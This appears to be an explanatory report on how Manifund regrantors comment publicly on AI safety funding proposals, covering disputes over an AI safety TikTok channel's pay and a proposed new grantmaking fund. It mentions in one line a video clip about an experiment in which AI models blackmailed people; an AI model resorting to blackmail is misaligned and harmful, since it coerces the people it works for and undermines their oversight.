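# Public comments by Manifund regrantors on AI safety funding proposals

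## How Manifund regrantors comment in public

Manifund is an American charity whose website lets anyone post a public proposal to raise money for a public-benefit project. Many of these projects are in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI. Part of the money comes through a regranting programme, in which donors give Manifund a sum to divide among people with expertise in the field, called regrantors. Each regrantor decides alone which projects to fund from their budget.

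Regrantors also comment beneath proposals under their own names. They ask applicants questions, praise plans, object to budgets and sometimes explain why they are not giving money. These comments can give applicants free expert advice, but future funders and employers may also read any criticism.

### From proposal to payment

An applicant describes the project, states how much money it needs, and sets a deadline and a minimum amount to raise. The applicant signs a grant agreement once the proposal is online. Visitors may then comment or pledge money. If the pledges reach the minimum before the deadline, Manifund pays the applicant.

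Regrantors can pick from these proposals or find projects themselves. When Manifund announced the programme in 2023, it expected most regrants to start with a conversation between regrantor and recipient and to take less than two weeks. Its staff check that each grant is legal and fits the charity's purposes. They can veto a grant for any reason, though Manifund says it will "strongly defer to regrantors' judgement". No committee has to agree on a decision or on the wording of a comment, so regrantors write their comments as personal opinions.

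Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and the recipient, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's write-up, and it keeps the comments visible. Manifund has recommended that grants unsuited to publication go through other funders. At the 2023 launch, one commenter thought that some details, such as an applicant's medical expenses, should eventually be visible only to donors. Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder, replied that in an ideal world almost no information would be private, and put the chance of Manifund changing course within a year at perhaps 30%. Another commenter observed that applicants with rare names are more exposed than someone called John Smith, because a search for a rare name leads straight to the proposal.

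Manifund argues for openness on the grounds that other people can use the information. *Why self-fund your regranting*, its appeal to wealthy donors, describes Manifund's public record of grants and the reasons for them as a public good, because funders can see which gaps remain. One of its examples is a survey of AI safety research that began with an $8,000 regrant. Chen mentioned the survey in a forum post, and Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, paid for the rest.

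Manifund regrantors give small sums by the standards of large foundations. *Where regrantors give*, the programme's data page, lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total. The website's front page gives a newer total of $5.64 million, out of $18 million that Manifund has moved to projects by every route. In its appeal for 2026, Manifund reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and it hopes to raise $5 million for a programme of about 35 regrantors. The data page's 2025 cycle runs from April 2025 to June 2026 and contains 146 grants, about half of them for $5,000 or less. Deliberating over a grant that small can easily cost a funder more than the grant is worth, which is one reason for letting individuals decide.

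### Two regrantors and what they write

Marcus Abramovitch is a managing partner at AltX, a hedge fund that trades cryptocurrency, and a former professional poker player. He does not claim to be a technical expert. On his profile, he calls himself "a very good judge of people" and says he will back a capable person he knows even when he cannot properly assess the research. Neel Nanda, by contrast, leads the Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a neural network. Many of his grants fund such work, though his largest, $200,000, went to Forethought, a group that studies how society should handle superintelligent AI. Nanda wrote that he had asked Forethought to apply.

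Abramovitch's comments date back to 2023 and vary widely. Many are just requests to talk. Under a proposal to isolate what an AI model knows about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, he wrote that it looked promising and asked, "Want to have a 30 min call about it?" After a call of about 45 minutes, he put the rest of his balance, about $24,000, into the project and posted his reasons. Before making other grants, he spoke to applicants for one to two hours. Most of the questioning therefore happens in private, so a reader who judges the programme by its public comments will underestimate how much feedback he gives the applicants he takes seriously.

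Abramovitch asks some questions in public. When an applicant sought funding to move into British technology and AI policy, he asked for a reference they might have in common and suggested a six-month loan instead of a grant. The suggestion gave the applicant another way to finance the same plan, and other readers could see that he was not yet ready to fund it.

The fullest comments are the write-ups that accompany grants. Manifund's form has headings for the points in favour, the donor's main reservations, how the amount was decided and any conflicts of interest. In 2023 Abramovitch gave $15,000 to a project on activation vector steering, a way of changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, which the applicant wanted to combine with brain–computer interfaces. Under reservations he wrote that he was not a good judge of whether the work was worth doing, and that the grant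 was "far more of a bet on the people than on the project". Donors can learn something from this about how the money gets spent, but the applicant learns little about the science. When he gave $20,000 to CaML, a project on AI systems' regard for animals, he disclosed under conflicts of interest that he sat on its board and had helped write the proposal.

Regrantors less often explain why they didn't fund a proposal. A PhD student at CHAI, an AI safety research centre, had asked for help with medical expenses. Abramovitch called it a really good idea and said he had not funded it because "there are things I want to do more". The student couldn't use that reply to improve the proposal, because the obstacle was Abramovitch's budget and the competition for it. His criticism of the budget for an AI safety TikTok channel was much more specific.

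Finally, regrantors sometimes report later on how a grant turned out. Abramovitch wrote publicly that the steering project had never raised enough to start, so his $15,000 was sitting in the researcher's account. He praised her honesty and remained "bullish" on her. He also wrote that Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher to whom he had given $25,000, was "crushing it" and could ask for more money. When regrantors choose to post such notes, outsiders can check their judgement against what happened.

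### Why most funders say little

Applicants rejected by other funders may get no reasons. The best-known defence of that practice comes from Linch, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a committee-run fund that has supported many individual AI safety researchers. Linch held that it is "rarely worth your time to give detailed feedback". In Linch's view, a quick remark seldom changes a plan in the right way, and it can do harm because applicants may over-react to anything a funder says. Changing a plan properly takes close attention and several calls. Even then, a rejected proposal rarely becomes one of the best, and the grantmaker could have used the time to find or speed up better grants.

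The founder of EA Romania, a national effective altruism group, answered this in *Grantmakers should give more feedback*. The founder had applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which, like LTFF, is part of EA Funds, and described its policy as no feedback by default and one sentence on request. The founder pointed out that Linch's argument is about detailed feedback and cannot justify giving none. The founder also thought silence was disrespectful to people who had spent time on their plans, and damaging in a movement that tells them to apply when in doubt. In *hamp's shortform*, hamp complained of a generic rejection from EA Funds with a link asking for feedback on the application process.

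Readers of the EA Romania post were divided. One who had assessed proposals said most of the weak ones were closer to making no sense than to missing one element, so honest feedback would be harsh and hard to deliver. Another complained that the author had not quantified the benefits or downsides. That objection is fair, but it also applies to Linch's side, since nobody in the exchange measured how long a useful paragraph takes to write.

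Funders can give feedback with less work than a personal letter takes. The same reader recalled a rejection from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a larger funder of AI safety organisations, saying the proposal had not ranked high enough among the rejections to receive detailed comments. The fund had already ranked its applications, so the message took almost no extra work. The reader gave up the project in that form and thought this was the right decision. *David Kristoffersson's quick takes* suggests that funders score every application on a fixed set of criteria and publish the statistics, perhaps letting applicants request some of their own scores by automated email.

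Manifund changes Linch's calculation in two ways. A regrantor who posts reasons is writing for donors and other funders as well as the applicant, so the same hour of writing is useful to more people. The applicant can also see whether other regrantors agree, and so is less likely to over-react to one of them. But regrantors are still short of time. A grant comes with a write-up, whereas turning a proposal down requires no action, so explaining the refusal is extra work. Abramovitch's own record fits this. His profile shows nearly thirty comments on projects he funded, but it shows him explaining a refusal on only two proposals he never funded.

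The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is now closing. Its outgoing lead explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other funders have moved into the field, that the managers have work they consider more valuable, and that some of the grants they were keenest on were legally complex and exposed the fund's parent charity to legal risk. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applications and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

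EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund has a full-time team, so it can't use a lack of full-time staff as an excuse. EA Funds promises quick replies, quarterly reports and sample write-ups explaining what the fund supported and why, but the launch announcement includes no similar promise to explain rejections. *Transformative AI Fund*, EA Funds' page for donors and applicants, gives the typical grant as $10,000 to $150,000, so the fund will compete with regrantors for many of the same people.

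### The odds of a reply

Nobody publishes the share of Manifund proposals that attract a regrantor's comment. The closest thing to an estimate comes from a critic on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, who complained that Manifund did not make clear to applicants how hard it was to get money. After scrolling through the open proposals, the critic judged that roughly two thirds had no funding and that about half of the rest had only part of what they wanted, in quite a few cases a trivial part. The critic also thought there was a good chance that nobody with a budget would evaluate a given application. At a conventional fund, someone who can approve an application will at least look at it.

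The two-thirds figure is a rough count by eye of proposals that were still raising money, so some may have been funded later. The critic conceded both points and said the picture was better than expected. A member of Manifund's team replied that its bar for significant funding was not very different from that of other AI safety funders, but that those funders don't show their unfunded applications publicly. LTFF's numbers make this plausible. According to a comment under *Grantmakers should give more feedback*, LTFF received about 911 applications in 2023 and funded 196, a little over a fifth. The commenter warned that the true success rate was higher because the total included withdrawn and irrelevant applications. Manifund's reply did not address the worry about going unread, which is harder to dismiss.

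In the same exchange, Manifund's side agreed that regrantors were less active than it would like, and said that historically many grants had gone out in the last months of the year, as the programme came to an end. The critic objected that applicants could not see that their chances rose then. Grants may well have increased late in the year in earlier cycles, but they did not in the latest one. The index on Manifund's data page contains 44 grants for April to June 2025 and 30 for October to December. The busiest quarter by value was January to March 2026, at roughly $580,000, well over half of which went to Forethought.

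Which regrantors are reading probably matters more than the month. Ryan Kidd, Chen and Nanda made 90 of the 146 grants in that cycle, so a proposal that interests none of them has far fewer likely readers than the list of 22 regrantors suggests. Applicants cannot easily approach them, either. A moderator deleted a comment on Nanda's profile and left a note that Manifund has asked people not to post requests for donations there. Grants also don't always come with an explanation. The data page quotes the regrantor's reasons for most of the largest grants, but it lists only the amount for Lauren Mangla's $30,000 grant for research on acausal interactions between AI systems.

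## The AI safety TikTok channel: a dispute over pay

In August 2025 Michaël Trazzi asked for $40,000 on Manifund to post AI safety clips on TikTok and YouTube for the last 20 weeks of the year. Trazzi had directed a documentary about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Over the previous month he had been making short clips from other people's interviews with well-known figures in AI, and the clips had passed a million views. He planned to post one to three a day and forecast 6.5 to 10 million views and at least 15,000 followers by the end of the year.

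All of the money was for his salary. He wanted $2,000 a week, or about $100,000 a year, and justified the rate as what he would earn if he returned to machine learning engineering in France. If he raised less, he would work fewer weeks.

### Nanda's question

Neel Nanda asked what messages and calls to action Trazzi hoped to broadcast. Jesse Richardson, a donor who is not a regrantor, asked what a bigger audience would lead to. Nathan Metzger, who gave $200, pointed out that some of the most popular clips barely touched on AI safety and that none of them included a call to action.

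Trazzi answered with a detailed plan. He would give priority to clips directly about safety, such as one with 176,000 views about an Anthropic experiment on blackmail by AI models. He would also post clips about AI's broader effects, because they bring in people who might watch the safety clips later. His example was a clip with 600,000 views in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained that ChatGPT logs would not be private in a lawsuit. Trazzi had deliberately left out calls to action because, he said, they make TikTok viewers leave instead of watching again, and the clip then reaches fewer people.

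He expected results to come more slowly. About 50,000 people had liked, shared, commented or followed, and TikTok would show them more of his clips. Around 0.5% of viewers opened his profile, where he had pinned three videos and planned to add a link to AI safety resources. He also argued that most people need to hear these ideas several times before they act on them.

Nanda called this "a pretty reasonable plan" and gave $8,000, enough for four weeks. He was "not confident this is a good idea", but he found it plausible and thought it was worth learning more. He did not say what result would count as success.

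### Abramovitch's objection

The project had raised $12,400 when Marcus Abramovitch came across it. He asked whether posting one to three clips a day was full-time work deserving a six-figure annual rate. He also asked whether someone who believed in AI safety would stop after "6 weeks and a day" if no more money arrived.

Trazzi replied that he spent five to six hours a day searching podcasts for the best moments, most of which he never posted, and another two to three hours editing and uploading. He said that if the money ran out, he might carry on part-time while fundraising, train someone else or write down his methods. He was also wary of asking for too little again. He had planned to finish the documentary in six weeks for $55,000, but it took 27 weeks and $157,000. His own pay came to about 9% of that, or a little over $500 a week.

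Abramovitch still doubted the hours. He also rejected the comparison with an engineer's salary because he thought people often overestimate what they could earn elsewhere and didn't think non-profit work should pay someone's maximum earning potential. His main argument was that he was "pretty confident" he could get four to five times the impact by hiring students, or people from the effective altruism movement in poorer countries. He suspected that Trazzi felt underpaid for the documentary and wanted to make up the difference, and said he was somewhat open to paying for that work retroactively instead.

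Trazzi denied that he was trying to recoup anything. He argued that a replacement on a fifth of the pay would have to build an audience from nothing, which might take months or fail, and stay motivated while few people were watching. He said the job also needed both video editing skills and a grasp of AI safety, a combination he had rarely found. He had tried explaining AI to editors with 10 to 20 years' experience and short-form editing to people who knew AI, and thought that training either group would take at least a month.

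Abramovitch accepted the start-up cost but thought the average effective altruist with an interest in the subject could learn the job. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel AI Species, disagreed. After talking to about 100 people in the movement who worked in media or wanted to, he put Trazzi in the top five for knowledge and judgement. He added that a video 10% better than its competitors can get ten times the views, so a small difference in skill could justify a large difference in pay. Spartz's comments are good evidence that Trazzi knew his trade but weaker evidence about this job, because Spartz was talking about content creation in general, whereas Trazzi was mostly selecting and editing other people's interviews.

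Austin Chen had given $2,000, partly because of the documentary, and acknowledged possible bias as one of the film's funders. Chen suspected that effective altruism should pay people a lot more, and was sympathetic to treating this grant as late payment for the film. Chen's biggest doubt was whether a creator could influence the message much by clipping existing interviews. Trazzi conceded that profoundly shaping the debate would take original work, but thought bringing neglected interviews to a new audience was valuable.

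Abramovitch apologised twice for singling Trazzi out. He said he had the same complaint about many AI safety projects, and had noticed this one because people he respected had funded it. He said he was explaining why he had chosen not to give, not telling others to withhold their money or asking Trazzi to return any. He did fund other video projects. In May 2025 he had given $5,000 to a documentary about AI risk that he called "fairly expensive", and that December he gave $20,000 to a new YouTube channel.

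### What the view counts can settle

At $2,000 a week for one to three clips a day, each posted clip cost about $95 to $286. A commenter called Cian, using rounder numbers, found this "weirdly expensive". Trazzi answered that a few successful clips bring in most of the views, and that donors were also paying for the clips he cut and discarded. Cost per view is therefore a fairer measure.

| Period | Views per week | Cost per thousand views |
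|---|---|---|
| Lower forecast | 325,000 | $6.15 |
| Higher forecast | 500,000 | $4.00 |
| Reported, 10–23 August | 1.3 million | $1.54 |
| Reported, 24 August–7 September | 1.2 million | $1.67 |

Trazzi put the price of TikTok advertising at $5 to $15 per thousand views, so at his lower forecast the channel would not have been much cheaper than advertising. The reported results were far better. One clip of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, accounted for 1.2 million of the 2.6 million views in the first two weeks. Without that clip, the cost would still have been only about $2.86 per thousand views. By 7 September Trazzi had 18,000 followers, more than his target for the whole year.

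These figures address only part of Abramovitch's criticism. He had distinguished between the impact of each dollar and the cost of getting the same result from someone else, and he was unsure about the first but confident about the second. Trazzi's view counts don't show what someone else would have achieved for less money. To match his cost per view in the first two weeks, someone paid $400 a week would have needed 260,000 views a week, a fifth of his total. A student might have managed that, or might have attracted almost no viewers in three months, but nobody hired one to find out. Since one clip can bring in nearly half of the views in a two-week period, a fair trial would need several people and much longer than two weeks.

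### What changed after the comments

The questions about messages had the clearest effect. Trazzi added a diagram of his strategy to the proposal. He also published his answer on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Why I'm posting AI safety related clips on TikTok*, where he wrote that people on Manifund had been asking. He told Chen that the comments had helped with "red-teaming the proposal", or looking for its weak points.

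The pay stayed at $2,000 a week. Trazzi conceded that Abramovitch was right to question the comparison with an engineer's salary, and he promised to update the proposal. He also made a stronger argument, that AI safety non-profits already paid him this rate for video work and he charged companies at least 30% more. In June 2026, that argument still appeared only in the comments, and the proposal still justified the pay by the French engineering salary.

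The project eventually raised $29,700, and Trazzi's list of transactions shows roughly who gave before the criticism. The first five gifts total $12,400, the amount Abramovitch mentioned. They include Chen's $2,000 and almost certainly Nanda's $8,000, since Trazzi thanked Nanda before replying to Abramovitch. Fundraising continued after the criticism, with seven more gifts bringing in the other $17,300. Only $1,000 of that came from a regrantor, Ryan Kidd, who gave in September.

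Richardson, one of the later donors, "basically" agreed with the objection about pay, then gave $800 despite "some qualms" about the salary. The gift was small for someone who later gave $100,000 to an AI lobbying project. Abramovitch may have influenced the amount, but Richardson had asked Trazzi how many hours the work took before mentioning Abramovitch's concern.

Trazzi lowered the goal from $40,000 to $29,700 because, he wrote, the work would get funding from outside Manifund once this money ran out. The lower goal covered about 15 weeks at the original pay rate.

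### The study Abramovitch promised

During the argument, Abramovitch said he was going to do a project on impact per dollar. He and Chen published it as *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* about a month later, on 12 September 2025. Chen wrote in the introduction for Manifund's newsletter that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that better estimates of their impact were needed.

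Abramovitch and Chen measured quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They started with the time people spent watching a channel, which is the number of views multiplied by the length of the videos and the share of each video that people watched. They then multiplied this by three ratings:

- Audience quality, where 1 stands for a person chosen at random from the whole world and influential or promising viewers score higher.
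- Fidelity, which covers how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing AI safety YouTuber.
- Alignment, from −1 to 1, for how closely the message matches what the person doing the rating wants viewers to hear.

Finally, they divided the adjusted minutes by cost, including the creators' unpaid time. Good channels got roughly 150 to 300 per dollar. For comparison, they calculated that paying people the average global income to watch videos would buy 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

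Abramovitch and Chen rated Trazzi's TikTok channel very poorly. They credited it with 18 viewer-minutes per dollar, apparently before adjusting for quality, and gave it a combined quality rating of 0.1. Trazzi objected that they had underestimated the channel's viewing time by a factor of ten. Abramovitch replied that he had privately asked Trazzi for viewer-minutes and received only views, so he had estimated the rest. Trazzi said the request came on the day Abramovitch then planned to publish, when Trazzi was away from his computer and couldn't add up the figures.

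They also disagreed about cost. Trazzi wanted to count only the $8,000 for his four weeks on the grant. Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks since the first TikTok at $2,000 each, or $26,000, because he was consistently including every creator's unpaid time. Trazzi accepted this figure for the calculation. Dividing 4.15 million viewer-minutes by $26,000 raised the channel's score from 18 to 160 viewer-minutes per dollar.

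The remaining disagreement was over the quality rating. Abramovitch had given the channel only 0.1 for fidelity, arguing that clips of other people's podcasts do not convey a message well. Trazzi first rated it 0.9 because viewers spent most of their watch time on clips several minutes long. A commenter named Neel, very probably Nanda, could not imagine 0.9 being reasonable for anything on TikTok, where people scroll from one video to the next. Trazzi agreed and halved the rating to 0.45. Using his own scores for audience and alignment, he calculated a combined rating of about 1.

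The result depends on which rating is used. With Trazzi's viewing time, Abramovitch's rating of 0.1 gives 16 adjusted minutes per dollar, about a tenth of what a good channel achieves. Trazzi's rating gives about 160, which would put his channel among the good ones. Correcting the data removed much of the original error, but the remaining tenfold gap comes from a disagreement about how much people take in from TikTok and who is watching.

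Other commenters questioned whether to count minutes watched at all. Michael Dickens suspected that the first minute someone watches matters far more than the hundredth, so he re-ranked the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok came first with 217, and the runner-up had 36. Spartz had defended Trazzi's skill and given him $2,000, but he was less enthusiastic about short videos. He said advertisers value short-form views at a tenth to a hundredth of long-form ones, and that he had decided against making short videos because their creators have so little influence over what viewers do next.

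Trazzi was disappointed by the errors and said that Abramovitch had turned down his offer to help or delay publication. Abramovitch sensed that Trazzi thought he was "out to get" him, and denied it. He said he and Chen had planned the study before the TikTok proposal appeared, and offered to prove it. He did acknowledge a general bias against projects he considered "free-spending". He had also published his spreadsheet and invited readers to enter their own ratings, which made his judgements easy to challenge. The study did not test his claim that students or cheaper workers could do the job, because it compared existing channels, none of which was a version of Trazzi's made by lower-paid people.

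## The AI Safety Research Fund: three regrantors question a new funder

Around June 2025, two months before Trazzi posted his TikTok proposal, Jaeson Booker asked for money to start a grantmaking charity. Booker is a software engineer and AI safety researcher who had previously posted proposals on Manifund for his own research. This time he asked donors to trust him and his advisers to choose which other people's work to fund, so questions about their judgement were likely.

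The AI Safety Research Fund needed at least $25,000 to start and aimed for $100,000. Anti Entropy, an American charity, had agreed that if Booker first raised some money, it would act as the fund's fiscal sponsor, accepting tax-deductible donations on its behalf. The first donations would cover the sponsor's fee, set-up costs and some grants, but the proposal gave no breakdown. Booker would run the fund full-time with three advisers: Kabir Kumar, founder of AI Plans; Seth Herd, an independent safety researcher; and Jobst Heitzig, who leads the SatisfIA research project.

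Booker wanted to raise money outside effective altruism, from people who worried about AI but had no easy way to act on their concern. They could give anything from $10 a month to a major gift. He promised applicants regular grant rounds with guaranteed decision dates, and a short first form so that people with little chance of funding would not waste their time. He also wanted to back early or unconventional projects that other funders overlooked.

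Booker would not use ordinary cost-effectiveness estimates because he thought the maths behind them was often meaningless and mostly served to justify intuitions after the fact. Instead, he would manage a portfolio as an angel investor does, making risky bets in the hope of finding a few "unicorns". He would judge the portfolio by how much research got done, how many people built on that research and what they learned. Cost-effectiveness estimates can be fragile, as the tenfold disagreement over Trazzi's channel later showed. But an angel investor eventually finds out what the shares are worth, and Booker did not say what result would show donors that the portfolio had failed. None of the three regrantors raised this problem in public.

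### Nanda asks what donors would gain

Neel Nanda asked why donors should give to Booker when they could give directly to AI safety organisations or through an existing fund such as LTFF. He wanted to know whether Booker had a record of making grants, other evidence of better judgement than the donors', or a plan to fix something other funders neglected.

Booker replied that donors would be betting on his ability to multiply the amount donated by ten, rather than on the fund making better decisions. He would do this by setting up the legal and operational structure and then raising money outside the movement. He didn't think LTFF could do the same, because most people aren't interested in its focus on the long-term future and it was already short of capacity. The tenfold figure was his guess at the untapped potential in 2025. He thought it could grow to a hundredfold or a thousandfold as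 AI improved, with billions of dollars going into AI safety in 2027.

This was candid about the missing track record, and it did identify a neglected opportunity. But if the case for the fund was now that it would bring in new donors, Booker needed to show that he could raise money, and he offered no evidence of that. The AI Safety Research Fund's prospectus, a longer document linked from the proposal, puts spending on AI safety at about $110–130 million a year, so ten times as much would be at least $1.1 billion. It sets the fund a target of $1 million or more a year, which is less than 1% of what the field already receives. Even if Booker was right about the untapped money, the tenfold figure gives little indication of how much of it this fund would raise.

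Another commenter, Anton Makiievskyi, asked why Booker did not become a Manifund regrantor, since everything was already set up and Manifund was looking for more regrantors. Booker was open to it, but he thought Manifund would not scale the way he needed and was not raising money from the people he wanted to reach. Chris Leong suggested regranting as a way to test whether the work suited him and to build credibility.

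### Abramovitch asks for examples

Marcus Abramovitch began by noting that he had already communicated his thoughts privately, then posted three questions:

1. Which gaps would the fund fill that a mix of the existing funders did not cover?
2. What critical or time-sensitive work were current donors neglecting?
3. Which donors was Booker working with who would give to AI safety but were not yet doing so?

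Booker addressed the first two together, with several examples. AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, had almost shut down for lack of money. Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, had struggled for years. Apart Research, a non-profit that organises safety research, had done better than expected with an LTFF grant, but LTFF was short of money and turned down its request for more. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had not replied to Apart in the expected time. Booker also pointed to the collapse of the FTX Future Fund and to sudden changes of direction at Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving. He argued that a field with so few large donors is exposed to shocks and tends to fund only the ideas those donors like. He had heard of people leaving safety research to work on making AI more capable because they could not depend on the funding.

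These examples are good evidence that funding was slow and unreliable, but weaker evidence for this particular fund. The organisations he named were all well known, whereas he proposed to look for obscure researchers and new projects. Manifund was also on Abramovitch's list of funders, and it was already helping one of the organisations, Apart, through two $5,000 grants that Kidd made in mid-2025. A new fund with $100,000 could have added to that, but could hardly have protected organisations of this size from the loss of a major donor.

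Booker also cited a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, which found that resources were inadequate for the scale of the problem. According to the prospectus, the survey covered 53 specialists and identified 15 research areas that were both important and likely to progress with another $10 million. That helps to answer the first question, but the bottlenecks listed in the survey also included a shortage of skilled researchers and uncertainty about which research was most promising. More money does not remove that uncertainty, and the grantmaker's job is to choose well despite it.

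Booker named no potential donors in his answer to the third question. He said the field did too much "whale hunting", or chasing billionaires, and that he was aiming for less wealthy individuals and grassroots campaigns. He may have had good reasons to keep donors' names private, but he could have said how many people he was talking to or how much they had pledged in total. He admitted that he did not know enough about Jueyan's AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which Abramovitch had mentioned, to say which gaps it filled. That was honest, but he needed to know because he was proposing to fill the gaps between funders.

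Abramovitch's part in this is hard to assess because of the private conversation. His questions would help any donor, and he gives no verdict on Booker in them. But readers learn from his opening line that he had formed views, and they may well assume these were unfavourable. On his profile, Abramovitch says he would much rather fund direct work, such as detecting deception in AI systems, than "a meta-org" that teaches independent researchers. He may therefore have had doubts about meta-orgs in general before he read the proposal.

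### Kidd's ranked advice

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, asked about the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM. He said it had the same grantmakers as LTFF but did not focus exclusively on the long term. The fund's *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023) had announced a "soft launch" covering technical research, policy and the development of new talent. Booker replied that ARM still seemed to be setting up and might run short of capacity, as LTFF had.

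Kidd shared that fear, but asked why another fund was the answer, since the same shortages of money and competent grantmakers could hold it back too. He thought the experience and reputation of ARM's grantmakers were "much higher than your proposed grantmakers, on average". He saw a larger gap for something like The Life You Can Save, which encourages the public to pledge money to recommended charities. He wrote that he wanted Booker's project to be "rescoped" along those lines rather than disappear.

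He then set out what he would do in Booker's place, in order:

1. Ask ARM what limits its capacity, and help to remove the limit.
2. If ARM cannot hire enough great grantmakers, build it a hiring pipeline.
3. If ARM lacks money, build a version of The Life You Can Save for AI safety and encourage mass donations to ARM.
4. If ARM's problems cannot be fixed, for instance because nobody is driving it and it refuses help, try regranting on Manifund first. If that goes well, consider a new fund.

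Kidd followed the comparison of experience with a list of steps, which gave Booker alternatives to dropping the idea or carrying on regardless. In it, Kidd suggested an easy first step and told Booker which facts should change his plan. Under the third step, Booker would still have raised money from the public, the part of the proposal he believed in most, but experienced grantmakers would have chosen the grants. The fourth was a way to build the track record that Nanda had asked about. Kidd noted that many early grantmakers at EA Funds had also worked at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, or Open Philanthropy.

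The list also let Booker correct Kidd: he said he had already contacted ARM and that its team had encouraged the creation of separate funds. He had raised the possibility of collaborating, and they had told him to come back in a few months, once they had settled their strategy. His reply covered much of the first step, but he didn't say what ARM had told him about its constraints. He didn't respond in the thread to the suggestion about The Life You Can Save.

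Later events support some of his doubts about ARM. In March 2026 the ARM Fund's *Grants* page described the fund as actively supporting projects, but the grants it listed were ones the fund's team had recommended for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). That month AISafety.com's directory of funders, *Funding* (2026), listed ARM as closed to applications. LTFF, Nanda's example of an alternative, is now closing. Kidd's advice assumed that the existing funds were more stable than they turned out to be.

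His caution about new funds was still reasonable. The same directory lists Lightspeed Grants, which gave out $8 million in 2023 and has been inactive since, and GiveWiki, which has shut down. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, a post defending that fund, says that proposed alternatives "often die quickly" or end up narrower than planned. Its author had an interest in making that claim, but these two examples fit it.

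The drawback of Kidd's frankness was that he publicly ranked named people. He compared the proposed grantmakers as a group, including advisers who had not written the proposal. He didn't say whose experience he found thin or which grants had earned ARM's team its reputation, so Booker had nothing specific to rebut. The remark carries more weight because Kidd leads MATS, and Booker's prospectus lists among his qualifications an online training programme that the researcher John Wentworth ran for MATS. A future employer who finds the thread may remember the ranking and skip the advice below it, though there is no evidence that this has happened to Booker. Donors also had a legitimate interest in the comparison, because a small fund mostly offers its grantmakers' judgement, which is difficult to discuss without discussing people.

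### Booker's worry about regranting

In his last comment in the thread, Booker addressed Kidd's fourth step. He wrote that he was interested in regranting but worried he would end up choosing projects for the sake of "looking good in the eyes of the other regranters" when something else needed the money more.

The worry is plausible, since regrantors can read one another's decisions and some later give money to one another's projects. Under the pressure Booker described, a regrantor who wants approval may back a fashionable project while privately doubting it. This differs from an information cascade, in which people copy a judgement because they think it is probably right. Still, Abramovitch's criticism of the TikTok grant shows that at least one regrantor was willing to disagree openly with colleagues he respected. Booker's own fund would have had the same problem, since small donors also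 have opinions about what looks good and usually know less about the research.

Abramovitch has since followed roughly the path Kidd recommended. After about three years as a regrantor, he started the Falcon Fund on Manifund in 2026, with encouragement from Austin Chen and a donation from Kidd. Its donors could read years of his grant write-ups before deciding whether to trust him.

### What became of the fund

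The Manifund appeal almost certainly failed to reach its minimum. In November 2026, Booker's profile listed no money received for the project, whereas Kidd's profile lists the gifts that MATS received. Neither Kidd nor Abramovitch lists a grant to the fund. The comments may have discouraged donors, but donors could have noticed the same weaknesses on their own, and many Manifund proposals raise nothing even without criticism from regrantors. Because the fund has no recorded gifts, we can't compare donations before and after the comments, as we could for Trazzi.

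Booker left the proposal largely unchanged. In April 2026 it still named Anti Entropy as the sponsor and gave September 2025 as the date of the first grant round. He did update the prospectus, however. By December 2025 it named a different sponsor, the Institute for Education, Research, and Scholarships, and marked the website and the opening for donations as complete. It also listed new advisers, including Pip Foweraker, who had run operations at Ashgro, an organisation that supports sponsored projects. Esben Kran, a co-founder of Apart, was to join once donations reached $1 million.

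The revised prospectus answers some of the regrantors' questions better than Booker had in the thread. It explains why he thought each existing fund would fail to attract ordinary donors. He thought Manifund, for example, required them to know too much about the research. The prospectus also gives the sort of detail Abramovitch's second question called for by naming three candidates for immediate funding: Aether, a group studying the safety of AI agents; Samuel Gélineau, a programming-language researcher; and Sandy Fraser, an engineer working on interpretability. The choice of Aether raises a new question, because Herd advises both Aether and the fund, whose advisers approve or reject grants. The prospectus mentions both roles but gives no rule for handling the overlap.

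The prospectus mentions donor interest from "many prominent VCs" (venture capitalists) but doesn't name any. It also says that the fund could succeed without readers' help and that their money would mainly make it happen sooner. For a donor weighing Nanda's question, that lowers the value of giving to the fund.

The fund was still seeking donations in 2026, but there is no sign that it has made a grant. Its first grants were due in October 2025, but the December 2025 prospectus did not mark them as complete. A May 2026 listing by Granted AI, a website that gathers funding opportunities automatically, reproduces text from the fund's site describing a new model. The fund would no longer take applications. Instead, scouts would nominate researchers, and the site would display a short queue of projects for donors to fund next. This is closer to Kidd's idea of recommending good causes to the public,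 although Booker has not said that Kidd influenced it. AISafety.com's directory did not list the fund, even though it includes funders that have closed.

Booker's forecast of much more money looks more plausible than it did in 2025, though the money is not coming mainly from the donors he expected. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a 2026 announcement of a public database of funding opportunities, predicts that billions will soon reach AI safety and describes a shortage of grantmakers able to spend it well, especially on small projects. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, identifies employees of leading AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation as important sources of funding. Booker had advertised his fund's independence from those companies. Chen also asks what would happen to safety funding if the companies' valuations collapsed, a concern similar to Booker's earlier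 complaint about relying on too few donors.

Booker has not commented on Manifund about the fund or the questioning since the thread ended, though he still uses the site. He gave $100 to the AI 2027 forecasting team in 2025, and his two later comments both urge support for other people's projects.

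## Timaeus, and how public comments affect reputations

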